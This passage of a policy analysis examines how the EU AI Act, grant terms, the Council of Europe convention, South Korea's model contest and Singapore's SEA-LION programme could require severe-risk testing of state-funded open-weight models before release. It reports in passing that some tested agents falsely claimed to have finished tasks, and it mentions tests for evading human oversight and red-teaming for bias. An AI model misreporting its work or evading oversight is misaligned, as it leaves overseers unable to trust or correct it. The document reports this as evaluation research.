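Both projects go beyond this on transparency, since they publish the data, or the means of reconstructing it, as well as a summary. KIberblick reports that Prelude's model card comes with the summary the Act requires. The Act therefore adds very little paperwork for a fully open developer, and it adds no requirements on severe risks until a model enters the systemic-risk category.

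A model enters that category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The same moving standard weakens the Seoul pledge, but the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has such capabilities. Training took roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for Prelude and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus. The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider what the model can do and how many people use it. So if Apertus 3 turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the Commission could legally impose the testing duties. But somebody would have to discover the ability first, and the Act does not require the Apertus team to look for it.

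The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply, but Apertus and Prelude came later and had no grace period. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

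A €15 million penalty would be severe for a university. Withdrawing an open model from the market would remove the official download page but leave existing copies in use. The AI Office's most useful power over an open developer is therefore to ask questions before the next release.

OpenEuroLLM's regulator is also close to its funder. The Commission's department for digital policy managed the grant call, and the AI Office is part of that department. This conflict of interest is milder than the one in Abu Dhabi, where the research council that owns TII would be judging its own product. The Commission does not own OpenEuroLLM, and quietly protecting 20 partners would be harder than protecting a single institute. But officials who have promoted a model as a step towards European independence may be reluctant to find it unsafe.

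### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet its duties under the Act and convince the AI Office by other means that it does.

Neither OpenEuroLLM nor the Swiss institutions were on the list of signatories to the Code that the Commission published in August 2025, and their latest release announcements do not mention signing. Aleph Alpha, a German company that helped found OpenEuroLLM, did sign, but for its own models. With the first release of Apertus, its team published a document explaining how it followed the Code and a summary of its training data in the EU's format.

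Signing the Code would not have led to severe-risk testing of either project's models. Its safety and security chapter includes much of what is in the Seoul pledge, but applies only to models with systemic risk. Its transparency chapter mostly covers duties from which open models are exempt, so the third chapter, on copyright, is the main one that would have applied.

OpenEuroLLM or Apertus could still adopt the safety chapter voluntarily, perhaps in a shortened form. Unlike the Seoul pledge, this would produce documents that a regulator already knows how to read.

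### What OpenEuroLLM's funder asked for

OpenEuroLLM acknowledges a Digital Europe grant but does not name the funding topic. The subject, programme and timing all match FINETUNE, so it was almost certainly that topic, which was worth €25 million and which the Commission opened for applications in February 2024. The European Commission's call document, *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), contains the terms. The Commission amended the document that May, but the topic's conditions stayed the same, according to a notice reproduced in Ideal-ist's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*.

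The call required the winner to release its model under an open licence and make "all relevant components" available, including the weights, the algorithms and the anonymised training data. Offering the model only through a website would not have met these terms. The Commission was paying for publication, so a partner that wanted to withhold a finished model would have had to explain to its funder why it was not delivering what it had promised.

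The call was much vaguer on safety. It asked for attention to performance, transparency and security "through appropriate testing procedures". Its performance indicators included "validation of the safety of the deployable model", alongside the size of the training data and the number of EU languages in which the model scores well. The call did not define safety or specify who had to test the model or when. The word "deployable" may exclude a base model such as Prelude, which its makers say nobody should deploy as it is.

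Each proposal also had to pass an ethics review before the Commission would fund it. Reviewers were to check principles such as human oversight, fairness and transparency, while the technical experts assessed whether the system could be relied on "not to cause unintentional harm". But the most important risks from open weights, such as a terrorist retraining the model, involve intentional harm. The reviewers also had only a plan to judge, since the review took place long before there was a model to test.

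The call also contained a restriction that fits poorly with open release. To address "security concerns", it envisaged that a European entity would license the model to European actors, and it limited the transfer and licensing of results under every topic. Where such limits apply, the European Commission's *DEP MGA* (2023), the template for Digital Europe grant agreements, requires a grant holder to get the Commission's prior approval before licensing its results to anyone established in a country outside the eligible group. The request has to identify the results, describe how the recipient might use them and assess the effect on the EU's security interests or strategic autonomy.

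Prelude's licence gives the same rights to everyone, including companies in the United States and China. If the signed agreement follows the template, the consortium presumably needed approval before it uploaded the weights. The launch announcement does not mention any approval. The Commission may have agreed in advance, or its officials may think that a call for an open licence already implies permission, since a licence that excluded most of the world would not be open in the usual sense.

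Whatever happened with Prelude, the clause matters for the government route because it lets a funder veto a model before release and gives it a reason to ask what the model could do. The clause is meant to keep the benefits of European research in Europe. But a model that made biological weapons easier to build would also threaten the EU's security interests, so the Commission could ask for test results before approving a worldwide licence. The Commission's standard contract already includes this power, which governments elsewhere usually have to negotiate.

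Suppose the consortium's safety team finds in late 2027 that the final model gives a non-expert useful help with a pathogen. Under the template, grant holders must publish their results "as soon as feasible", subject to security rules and legitimate interests, so the partners would have grounds for a delay. They would still have to deliver an open model to the Commission by 31 January 2028. They could ask for an extension, or for an amendment allowing them to release a weaker version. If the Commission refused both, they could lose part of the grant by keeping the model private.

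The Commission's financial leverage would be limited by then. It normally pays about 80 per cent of a Digital Europe grant at the start and the rest in later payments. It can reduce the final amount or demand money back if a partner breaches the agreement, but recovering money from universities in several countries is slow and unpleasant. Supercomputer time is a better lever, because the consortium needs more of it before it can train the model. EuroHPC could make the next large allocation depend on a plan for testing the trained model.

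The simplest improvement would be for the Commission to require a report on severe risks one month before each major release and have someone outside the consortium check it. The consortium already has a dated schedule for models, data and reports, so this report could be added to it. An outsider could also suggest this to the partners directly. Hajic's slides describe an advisory board of open-source developers, legal experts and language model specialists from inside and outside the EU. A specialist in dangerous capabilities would fit easily on this board, although it only gives advice.

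### Why a Swiss project followed EU rules

Switzerland is not in the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. The release notice for the first version, reproduced on an open-source forum as *Apertus*, nevertheless says the team took the AI Act's "transparency obligations" into account, along with Swiss data protection and copyright law.

The most direct reason is that the Act probably applied. Its reach does not depend on where a developer is based, and a model on Hugging Face is as easy to download in Munich as in Zurich. A European hospital or company that builds on Apertus also has to understand its own legal position, so documentation makes Apertus easier to choose. In EPFL's *Apertus*, Martin Jaggi, another of the project's leaders, described the model as a "blueprint" for trustworthy and sovereign AI, which would be of little use if Europeans could not legally follow it. Swiss institutions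 have also been able to take part in the Digital Europe programme since 2025, so they have an interest in working to the EU's standards.

Compliance also took little effort. The team already planned to publish its data and code, so it could write the required summary without revealing any secrets. The copyright work took more effort, because the team had to remove material it could have used. Apertus is one of the few cases so far in which a state-funded developer did something before release that matched a government's rule. The rule was not the only reason, since Swiss law and the researchers' own principles supported the same steps.

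The EU got this result without a summit, a pledge or a negotiation with the Swiss government. But the example is weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a demand it disliked. Access to the EU market is worth most to a company that earns money there. ETH Zurich and EPFL give Apertus away, so exclusion would lose them users and hurt their reputation but barely reduce their revenue. A developer can also withhold a model from Europe and publish it everywhere else. In 2024, the licence for Meta's first Llama models that could process images withheld rights to those models from people and companies based in the EU. The weights still reached the rest of the world, and the restriction did not physically stop anyone in Europe from using a copy.

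An EU rule against releasing a dangerous model would therefore work best on developers that want European users, partners or grants. The Apertus team wants all three. TII is less interested in Europe, although the Act can apply to Falcon in the same way when people in the EU download it. TII may have more duties than the Apertus team, because its own licences come with an acceptable use policy and less clearly qualify for the open-source exemption.

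The Apertus team also has limited ability to comply with the law after release. When people ask it to delete their personal data, it cannot remove the data from models that others have already downloaded. It said it would instead offer a filter that users can apply to the model's output, and advised them to download a new version of the filter every six months. This is a sensible substitute for control, but it depends on thousands of users remembering to update and apply the filter. A similar filter for dangerous biology would not stop the people it was meant for, because they could choose not to use it.

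### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first AI treaty that would legally bind the states that join it. The Seoul ministers' statement, which Switzerland and the EU also joined, is not legally binding.

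The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and Switzerland, among others, have signed the convention, but signing alone does not make them parties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Too few had done so by the end of 2025. For Apertus, the date Switzerland ratifies matters more. The Swiss government signed in March 2025 and planned to put the necessary changes to Swiss law out for consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament would still have to approve them.

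States that join the convention must ensure that public authorities, and private actors working on their behalf, use AI in a way that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other private actors, a state must address the risks but can choose whether to apply the convention's duties to them or take other suitable measures.

If Switzerland had already ratified, the main provisions would affect a release of Apertus as follows.

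| Article | What it provides | Effect on a release of Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs | Clearly covers a hosted chat service, less clearly a file of weights |
| 3(1)(a) | Covers public authorities and private actors working for them | Probably covers ETH Zurich and EPFL, which are federal public institutions |
| 3(1)(b) | Requires states to address risks from other private actors | Covers companies that build on Apertus, by whatever means Switzerland chooses |
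| 3(3) | Exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use | Covers most of the training, but not the release |
| 4 and 5 | Protect human rights and democratic processes | Apply, but do not mention particular tests |
| 8 to 12 | Cover transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability | Apertus already does much of this through its open data and documentation |
| 14 and 15 | Give remedies and safeguards to people whom AI systems significantly affect | Fall mainly on users, such as a canton that relies on Apertus for a decision |
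| 16 | Requires states to have measures for assessing and reducing risks | Could require a test before release |

The convention would cover Apertus more easily than the law of state responsibility does. The Council of Europe's explanatory report counts independent public entities as public authorities, so it should not matter that the universities run their own affairs or that training a model is not an exercise of governmental power. OpenEuroLLM would be more complicated because it includes both universities and companies. The EU intends to carry out its part of the convention largely through the AI Act, so the convention would probably change little for the consortium.

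The definition in Article 2 is a more serious obstacle. The Apertus team publishes weights, which do nothing until someone loads them into software and gives them an input. The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, while the convention mentions only systems. A lawyer for the universities could argue that the system comes into existence on the user's computer. The reply is that the convention covers activities throughout a system's life, including design and development, and a developer that supplies the central part is surely involved in those. CSCS also offers Apertus 1.5 to Swiss researchers as a hosted service, which is a system under any reading of the definition. It would be odd for the convention to cover that service but not the weights, since CSCS can switch off the service but nobody can recall the published weights.

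The research exemption ends when a system becomes available for use. It does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, such as a trial on members of the public without their knowledge. Training Apertus on a supercomputer would normally be exempt. The exemption would no longer apply once the team had published the model, but it might encourage the team to leave all its risk assessment until just before publication.

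Article 16 comes closest to a rule on release. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures should reflect the severity and likelihood of harm and require testing before first use "where appropriate". Whether that amounts to testing for severe risks depends on what a state considers a human rights risk.

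A pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, and the European Court of Human Rights already expects states to protect people from dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found a violation of the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people living nearby. The authorities had not acted on an expert report that warned them of the danger two years earlier. By analogy, a state that knew its university was about to publish a model with dangerous biological skills would arguably have to act.

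The duty is hard to apply to Apertus because it depends on known danger. The Turkish authorities had a report, but nobody has a comparable one on Apertus, and the duty gives a state little reason to commission one. Article 16 also focuses on a system's context and intended use. An assessor who followed it would ask whether the Ticino translation service might distort a letter about someone's residence permit, or whether the model performs worse in Romansh than in German. Those are good questions, but the answers would not show how the model behaves after a hostile user has retrained it. The convention sets no level of danger, requires no outside evaluator and lets each state decide when a test is appropriate. Article 16(4) mentions bans on certain uses of AI systems, but not on the publication of models.

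Switzerland could fill these gaps when it writes its own law. A single provision could require public institutions to test general-purpose models for severe misuse, both before and after retraining, and to publish the results before releasing the weights. Researchers would still be free to choose what to study, so the provision would interfere with academic freedom much less than an order to withhold a particular model. It would also be easier to enact now, when Apertus would almost certainly pass the test, than after a model had failed.

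## South Korea and Singapore, signatories with their own models and safety institutes

South Korea's AI law has been in force since January 2026, while Switzerland has yet to write its own. The South Korean government also signed the Seoul Declaration, funds open-weight models and has an AI safety institute. Singapore has no general AI law, but it too signed the declaration, funds open-weight models and has a safety institute. If an international commitment can reach state-funded developers through their governments, it should do so in these two countries.

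South Korea has come closest to reaching state-funded developers through their government. Its safety institute has tested government-funded models, but apparently only after the developers had published them, and the results had little effect on which developers kept their funding.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in June 2025 to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. The goal was a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Fifteen consortia applied, and the ministry chose five.

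According to *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, the teams receive AI chips, data the state buys for all of them, money to prepare their own data, and the right to use the title "K-AI company". The ministry assesses the teams about every six months and drops the weakest. It plans to support the winners through 2027.

The chips are the most valuable part. The ministry promised each remaining team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768. An official put the cost of renting them for six months at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). That is a lot for a start-up such as Upstage, but not for SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator. The companies leading the teams are private, so they count as state-funded developers only for the models they build in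 this contest.

| Team leader | First model | Second model | Score on a general index, August 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | In the third stage |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 | A.X K2 | 35 | In the third stage |
| Upstage | Solar Open | Solar Open2 | 37 | In the third stage |
| Motif Technologies | Joined later | Motif 3 | 47 | Out in August 2026 |
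| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X SEED | None | None | Out in January 2026 |
| NC AI | VAETKI | None | None | Out in January 2026 |

Artificial Analysis runs the index. Motif 3 scored 47, which the ministry said put it tenth in the world, and MBZUAI's K2 Horizon got the same score a few weeks later. Motif was still eliminated, and the vice-minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, said its model had done somewhat worse on usability, which carried a lot of weight (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but it was not reinstated.

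The third evaluation was under way in October 2026, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027. The contest may matter less by then. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate programme for frontier models, due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. The older contest will shift towards models for particular industries. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the country needed the new programme partly to respond to cybersecurity threats.

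### Openness and independence

Ryu said in January 2026 that the government wanted participants to give their results back as open source, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). They have largely done so. In August the ministry announced that all four remaining teams had published their second models. These are open-weight models rather than fully open ones like Apertus. SK Telecom, for example, planned to release A.X K1 as open source but disclose only parts of its training data, according to its press release, AAP's *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1, Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model*.

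The ministry has been much stricter about independence. Each team has to design its own model. It may use open-source software and designs, but it has to reset the weights and train them itself. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for using another developer's weights, unchanged, in the parts of its model that process video and audio, even though Naver Cloud had enough points to stay in the contest and told the ministry that these parts were a small proportion of the model.

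So the ministry can set a technical condition, check it in a team's technical report and training logs, and remove a large company that fails. It has not set one for safety. The contest has an "ethical" standard, but Digital Today describes it as respecting licences and disclosing what a model was based on.

### How much safety counts

Safety counted towards the score in the first evaluation, in which benchmarks were worth 40 points out of 100, a review by outside experts 35 and users' opinions 25. A test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, accounted for ten of the benchmark points and covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety. The AI Safety Institute helped with the reliability and safety parts.

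In the second evaluation, the ministry raised the NIA test to 15 points and expanded it to seven areas, adding Korean and instruction-following, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). If each area counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100 in both rounds.

Even those two points can hardly have affected the result. In the second round SK Telecom had the highest NIA score, 13.4, and the four teams averaged 13.05, so no team can have scored below 12.0. The best and worst totals across the seven areas therefore differed by at most 1.4 points, compared with a gap of 5 points in users' opinions.

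The outside experts may have considered safety too. The ministry said LG's model did well on reliability and risk management, and LG had the highest score in the expert review. But safety was not one of the review's three headings, which *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists as strategy and technology, results and plans, and wider effects. Fifteen of the 35 points were for wider effects, such as a team's contribution to the country's AI industry.

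The ministry published the top score in each category but no separate safety score, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the models did badly. They also cannot tell whether the test measured anything besides refusals, which fine-tuning can remove.

### Testing after publication

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024. *AI Safety Assessment*, the institute's description of its work, covers models that could help someone make or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. These are the risks that matter most for open weights. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute evaluated 42 South Korean and foreign models.

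The ministry confirmed in August 2026 that none of those tests took place before a model's release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The article adds that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model in advance. The ministry replied that few governments publish test results for commercial models. It did not say whether it would introduce testing before release.

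A bad safety score in the contest could have lost a team some points, but it came too late to keep the weights private. The five teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025, and the evaluation followed in January. On 11 August 2026, the ministry announced that the second models were already open source, a week before it announced the results of the second evaluation.

In an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, the institute's director counted the safety evaluation for the contest among its achievements, but called access to models before release its main unsolved task. He said companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to test something, so it needs diplomacy and new rules. He also stressed that the institute cannot approve or stop a release, but supplies evidence, while companies and the government decide.

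South Korea may well need diplomacy to deal with a foreign company such as OpenAI. In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on methods for testing high-risk abilities, and the ministry signed one with Anthropic. But the contest's teams depend on the ministry for chips and already hand over their models for evaluation, so the ministry could simply ask for each model a month before the team uploads it.

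This would work better than the European Commission's leverage over OpenEuroLLM, because the Commission pays most of a grant at the start, while the South Korean ministry decides every six months whether a team gets more chips. But the ministry loses that leverage over a team once it eliminates it. The company that owns Motif 3, the strongest model of the second round by the ministry's preferred index, has already been eliminated.

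Other governments do test models before release, at least closed ones. Money Today describes a British test of an OpenAI model on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. In the United States, five companies were taking part in government tests before release. At a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, officials and companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most dangerous closed models, and also leaving out open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most.

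### The institute's independence

The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research body under the same ministry that runs the contest. ETRI was also a member of the NC AI consortium, so when the institute helped to test five models in January 2026, one of them was a model ETRI had helped to build. There is no sign that this affected the scores, and NC AI came last. But a safety condition would make this kind of conflict of interest more serious, because the institute would then be helping to decide whether ETRI's competitors could continue.

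The ministry also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the contest to show that South Korea can compete with the United States and China, and a published safety failure would undermine that message. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the institute's list of 42 evaluations included the models and the kinds of test but not the results. People in the industry suspected that the institute was reluctant to reveal how far the contest's models trailed the leading foreign ones. The director has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the model's developer refuses.

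Before that promise, the only detailed result for a South Korean model was for Kanana Essence 1.5, whose maker, Kakao, led none of the contest's teams. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the model did better on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. Both came out in 2024, so the comparison was not very demanding.

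Capacity is a more practical obstacle. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish takes far more computing power than asking it a set of questions, and the director has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks. He also wants private firms to take on specialised tests because the institute cannot do them all. But the institute tested 42 models in 16 months, so three every six months should be manageable.

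### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act combined 19 bills, according to the OECD, and covers industrial support as well as regulation. Three of the duties it imposes could matter for the contest's models.

The first concerns transparency. A company that offers people a generative AI service must tell them they are dealing with AI and label what it produces. This applies to SK Telecom when it runs a chatbot on A.X K2. It has little to do with uploading the weights, because whoever builds a service on them must do the labelling.

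The second applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people supervise the system. A general-purpose model is not high-impact just because someone could use it to sort job applications, so this duty too falls mainly on businesses that build on the model.

The third duty, on safety, comes closest to the Seoul texts. The developer of a very large model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for dealing with accidents, and report to the ministry on what it has done. The government set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, with further conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious the risks are.

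The state's own chips are too few to reach that threshold in one stage of the contest. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a large training run typically gets around 40 per cent of that. If a team used all 1,000 chips for one model for six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, the total would be:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

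The South Korean threshold is seven times higher. A team could add its own chips or use a faster, less precise method, but it also needs some of the chips for experiments. The safety duty therefore almost certainly applies to none of the models released so far.

The same total exceeds 10<sup>25</sup>, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. If a South Korean team used its whole allocation on one model and let Europeans download it, European law, but not South Korean law, could require the team to test the model for severe risks.

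The new frontier programme could produce the first state-funded South Korean model that the safety duty covers. The government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Even if these chips were no faster than B200s, they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over four months.

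The duty would still leave the decision about release to the developer, because the Act does not require an outside test or the ministry's permission. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The government's investment gives it a stronger position. It intends to put the public money into the frontier programme as equity, and a shareholder can negotiate for a say in major decisions, which might include whether to publish a model.

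### The technology deal with the United States

South Korea and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on 29 October 2025. It is a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and other technologies.

The deal's section on AI is mostly about trade and innovation. The two governments want to promote exports of American and South Korean AI technology, protect that technology and avoid burdensome rules. On safety, they encourage the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the South Korean institute to work together on ways of measuring AI systems, industry standards and understanding what the most advanced models can do. The deal does not require tests for particular models or restrict the publication of weights.

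It goes a little further than what the United States and the UAE have published about their agreement, because it names the two bodies that would do the testing. But the United States has less leverage over South Korea. American exporters could already send advanced chips there on the favourable terms that the UAE received only in July 2026, so Washington has no list of approved South Korean buyers to expand or cut.

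The memorandum could still help the South Korean institute. Its American counterpart has experience testing unreleased models, and the two could examine a contest model together before its release. Neither government has announced such a test.

### SEA-LION

Singapore's government funds a family of models called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) through its National Research Foundation. AI Singapore, a national research programme based at the National University of Singapore, builds them. In December 2023 the government announced a S$70 million language-model programme, which AI Singapore runs with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the regulator for digital industries, and A*STAR, a public research agency.

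AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch but has since adapted other developers' models to languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The fourth generation, which it began releasing in August 2025, includes versions based on Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. The South Korean ministry would have disqualified all of these versions because they build on other developers' models.

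Building on another model saves money and can also limit how much danger the new model adds. Anyone who wants a dangerous version of Gemma can already download Gemma, so a version with better Thai adds little danger unless the extra training brings new skills. Google also tested Gemma 3 for its potential to help people make harmful substances, and judged the risk low. An American company therefore did the severe-risk test behind the main SEA-LION model of 2025.

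AI Singapore's own evaluations mostly cover language and culture. It ranks models on the SEA-HELM benchmark, which includes a section on recognising toxic language. It has also warned users that it had not trained the SEA-LION models to be safe, and that they should do this training themselves before offering a service. This honest warning resembles OpenEuroLLM's about Prelude.

The Singaporean government has tested SEA-LION at least once. In late 2024 IMDA organised a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries used English and their own languages to try to provoke biased answers from SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Cohere's Aya. The challenge revealed stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and religion that English-language tests tend to miss. It did not cover weapons or hacking, and SEA-LION was already available for anyone to download.

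Singapore's AI safety institute is at a different university, Nanyang Technological University. It has not announced any pre-release test of a SEA-LION model. Such a test would be easy to arrange, since IMDA helps run the model programme and funds the centre that houses the institute.

### The Statement of Intent and the network of institutes

The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration's annex on scientific cooperation. In this Statement of Intent, reproduced in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), they praise the creation of AI safety institutes and express a "shared ambition" to form an international network.

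Under the text, cooperation between governments "may include" exchanging test methods and data, building shared technical resources, monitoring accidents, and telling one another about models' abilities and risks "as appropriate". It contains no request for any government to test a model or to get access before release. Its description of the institutes' work refers to AI systems that are "commercially and publicly available", a stage that is too late for an open-weight model.

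The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the American institute had already done with its own. The new name fits the network's joint exercises, which have mainly studied how to test.

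| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Models | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented facts, several languages | Llama 3.1 405B | Small differences in set-up change the results |
| Early 2025 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English |

A third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents, testing them for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore helped lead all three exercises, and South Korea's institute helped with the tests in Korean.

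The three models in the table came from private companies that had already published them. There is no public record of the network testing any state-funded open model before its release. In August 2026 the ministry stated that the South Korean institute had not yet tested any model before release, which rules out such a test in any earlier exercise that included South Korea.

The South Korean and Singaporean institutes also published a joint report in June 2026 on agents that leak sensitive information while following ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks were not necessarily careful with data, and some claimed to have finished a job when they had not used the tools it required. The report is more detailed than anything the South Korean institute had released before, but it identifies the models only as A, B and C, so readers cannot connect a failure with a developer.

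The UAE had still not joined the network by the time it changed its name. The UAE's absence from the Seoul Declaration does not fully explain this, because Kenya had also joined only the ministers' statement and still became a founding member. The UAE could presumably ask to join if it chose a body to represent it. TII would be a poor choice, for the same reason that ETRI is an awkward parent for the South Korean institute.

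Membership in the network would give Emirati officials test methods and colleagues to consult, including some who have tested models in Arabic or for biological risks, but it would not oblige them to test Falcon. South Korea and Singapore have been members from the start, and neither is known to have used the network to test its national models.

### What goes back to Seoul

The institutes are the clearest result of the summit. South Korea's president announced there that his country would set one up, and it opened six months later. A month after the opening, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which also provides for an institute, so the law confirmed an existing body. Singapore named its institute during the summit by giving a new role to a research centre dating from 2022.

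The South Korean institute says it bases its list of nationally important risks on global discussions, and its first two examples closely follow the wording of those in the ministers' statement. The joint tests with Singapore are the kind of cooperation that the Statement of Intent describes. Without the meetings of 2023 and 2024, the two institutes probably would not have existed or worked together so soon.

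The models and the rules that bind them did not originate with the summit. Singapore announced its language model programme five months before it, and South Korea started its contest a year after it, for the sake of economic independence. South Korean legislators were already working on AI bills before the summit, and a 2023 American executive order had included a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

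The evidence that the summit influenced the safety points in the contest is mixed. The ministry would probably have included a few safety questions anyway, since South Korea has other public bodies that test technology, but the institute gave it specialists to consult. If the ministry makes a test before release a condition of the third stage or of the frontier programme, those specialists will carry it out, and the summit will deserve part of the credit.

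The Seoul company pledge had even less effect on the contest. Of the companies leading teams, only Naver had signed it, and Naver had published a safety framework as promised. The ministry removed Naver's team in the first round for breaking the rule on independence, and none of the three companies still competing has signed the pledge.

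## Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose government did not sign at Seoul

China signed none of the government texts at Seoul, but in July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks. TII signed the company pledge but is not known to have published such a framework. South Korea and Singapore signed every government text, and neither is known to have tested a national model before its release.

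A developer can write a framework even if its government did not sign at Seoul. But China had signed other texts, and there is no public evidence that the framework has delayed any of the laboratory's own models.

### The laboratory and its open models

The laboratory opened in 2020 with support from Shanghai's city government. It does not appear to publish a breakdown of its income, so it is hard to say how much comes from the city and how much from national programmes. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to China's open-weight models generally, but saw no guarantee that it would continue.

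The laboratory released its first InternLM language model in 2023 and later added the Intern-S series for scientific work. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a version with a trillion parameters. In September 2026 two more models appeared on the national supercomputing network's website, where anyone can download the weights (Zhao, 2026, *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*). Atria Dawn Preview is an agent model that the laboratory built on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Intern-S2 is meant for long research tasks. On 25 November the InternLM team released Sage-Interaction, a voice model with 9 billion parameters (Yang, 2026, *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction*).

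Intern-S2 is the most interesting of these for safety. Zhao reports that it matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed Google model, on difficult mathematics and did well on tests of understanding and designing biological molecules. The biological skills are useful in medicine, but they are also the kind that a biological threshold is meant to cover.

### China's record at the summits

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. The signatories affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring its safety, including through testing.

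Chinese officials attended the ministers' session at Seoul in May 2024, but China did not join the ministers' statement or the leaders' declaration. In Paris in February 2025, it signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The Paris statement contains little about severe risks and sets no thresholds.

Before the Seoul summit, China had therefore accepted the general principle of testing, but it did not accept the ministers' more specific language on outside evaluations. During the Paris summit, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*). Shanghai AI Laboratory is a member.

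### Yellow lines and red lines

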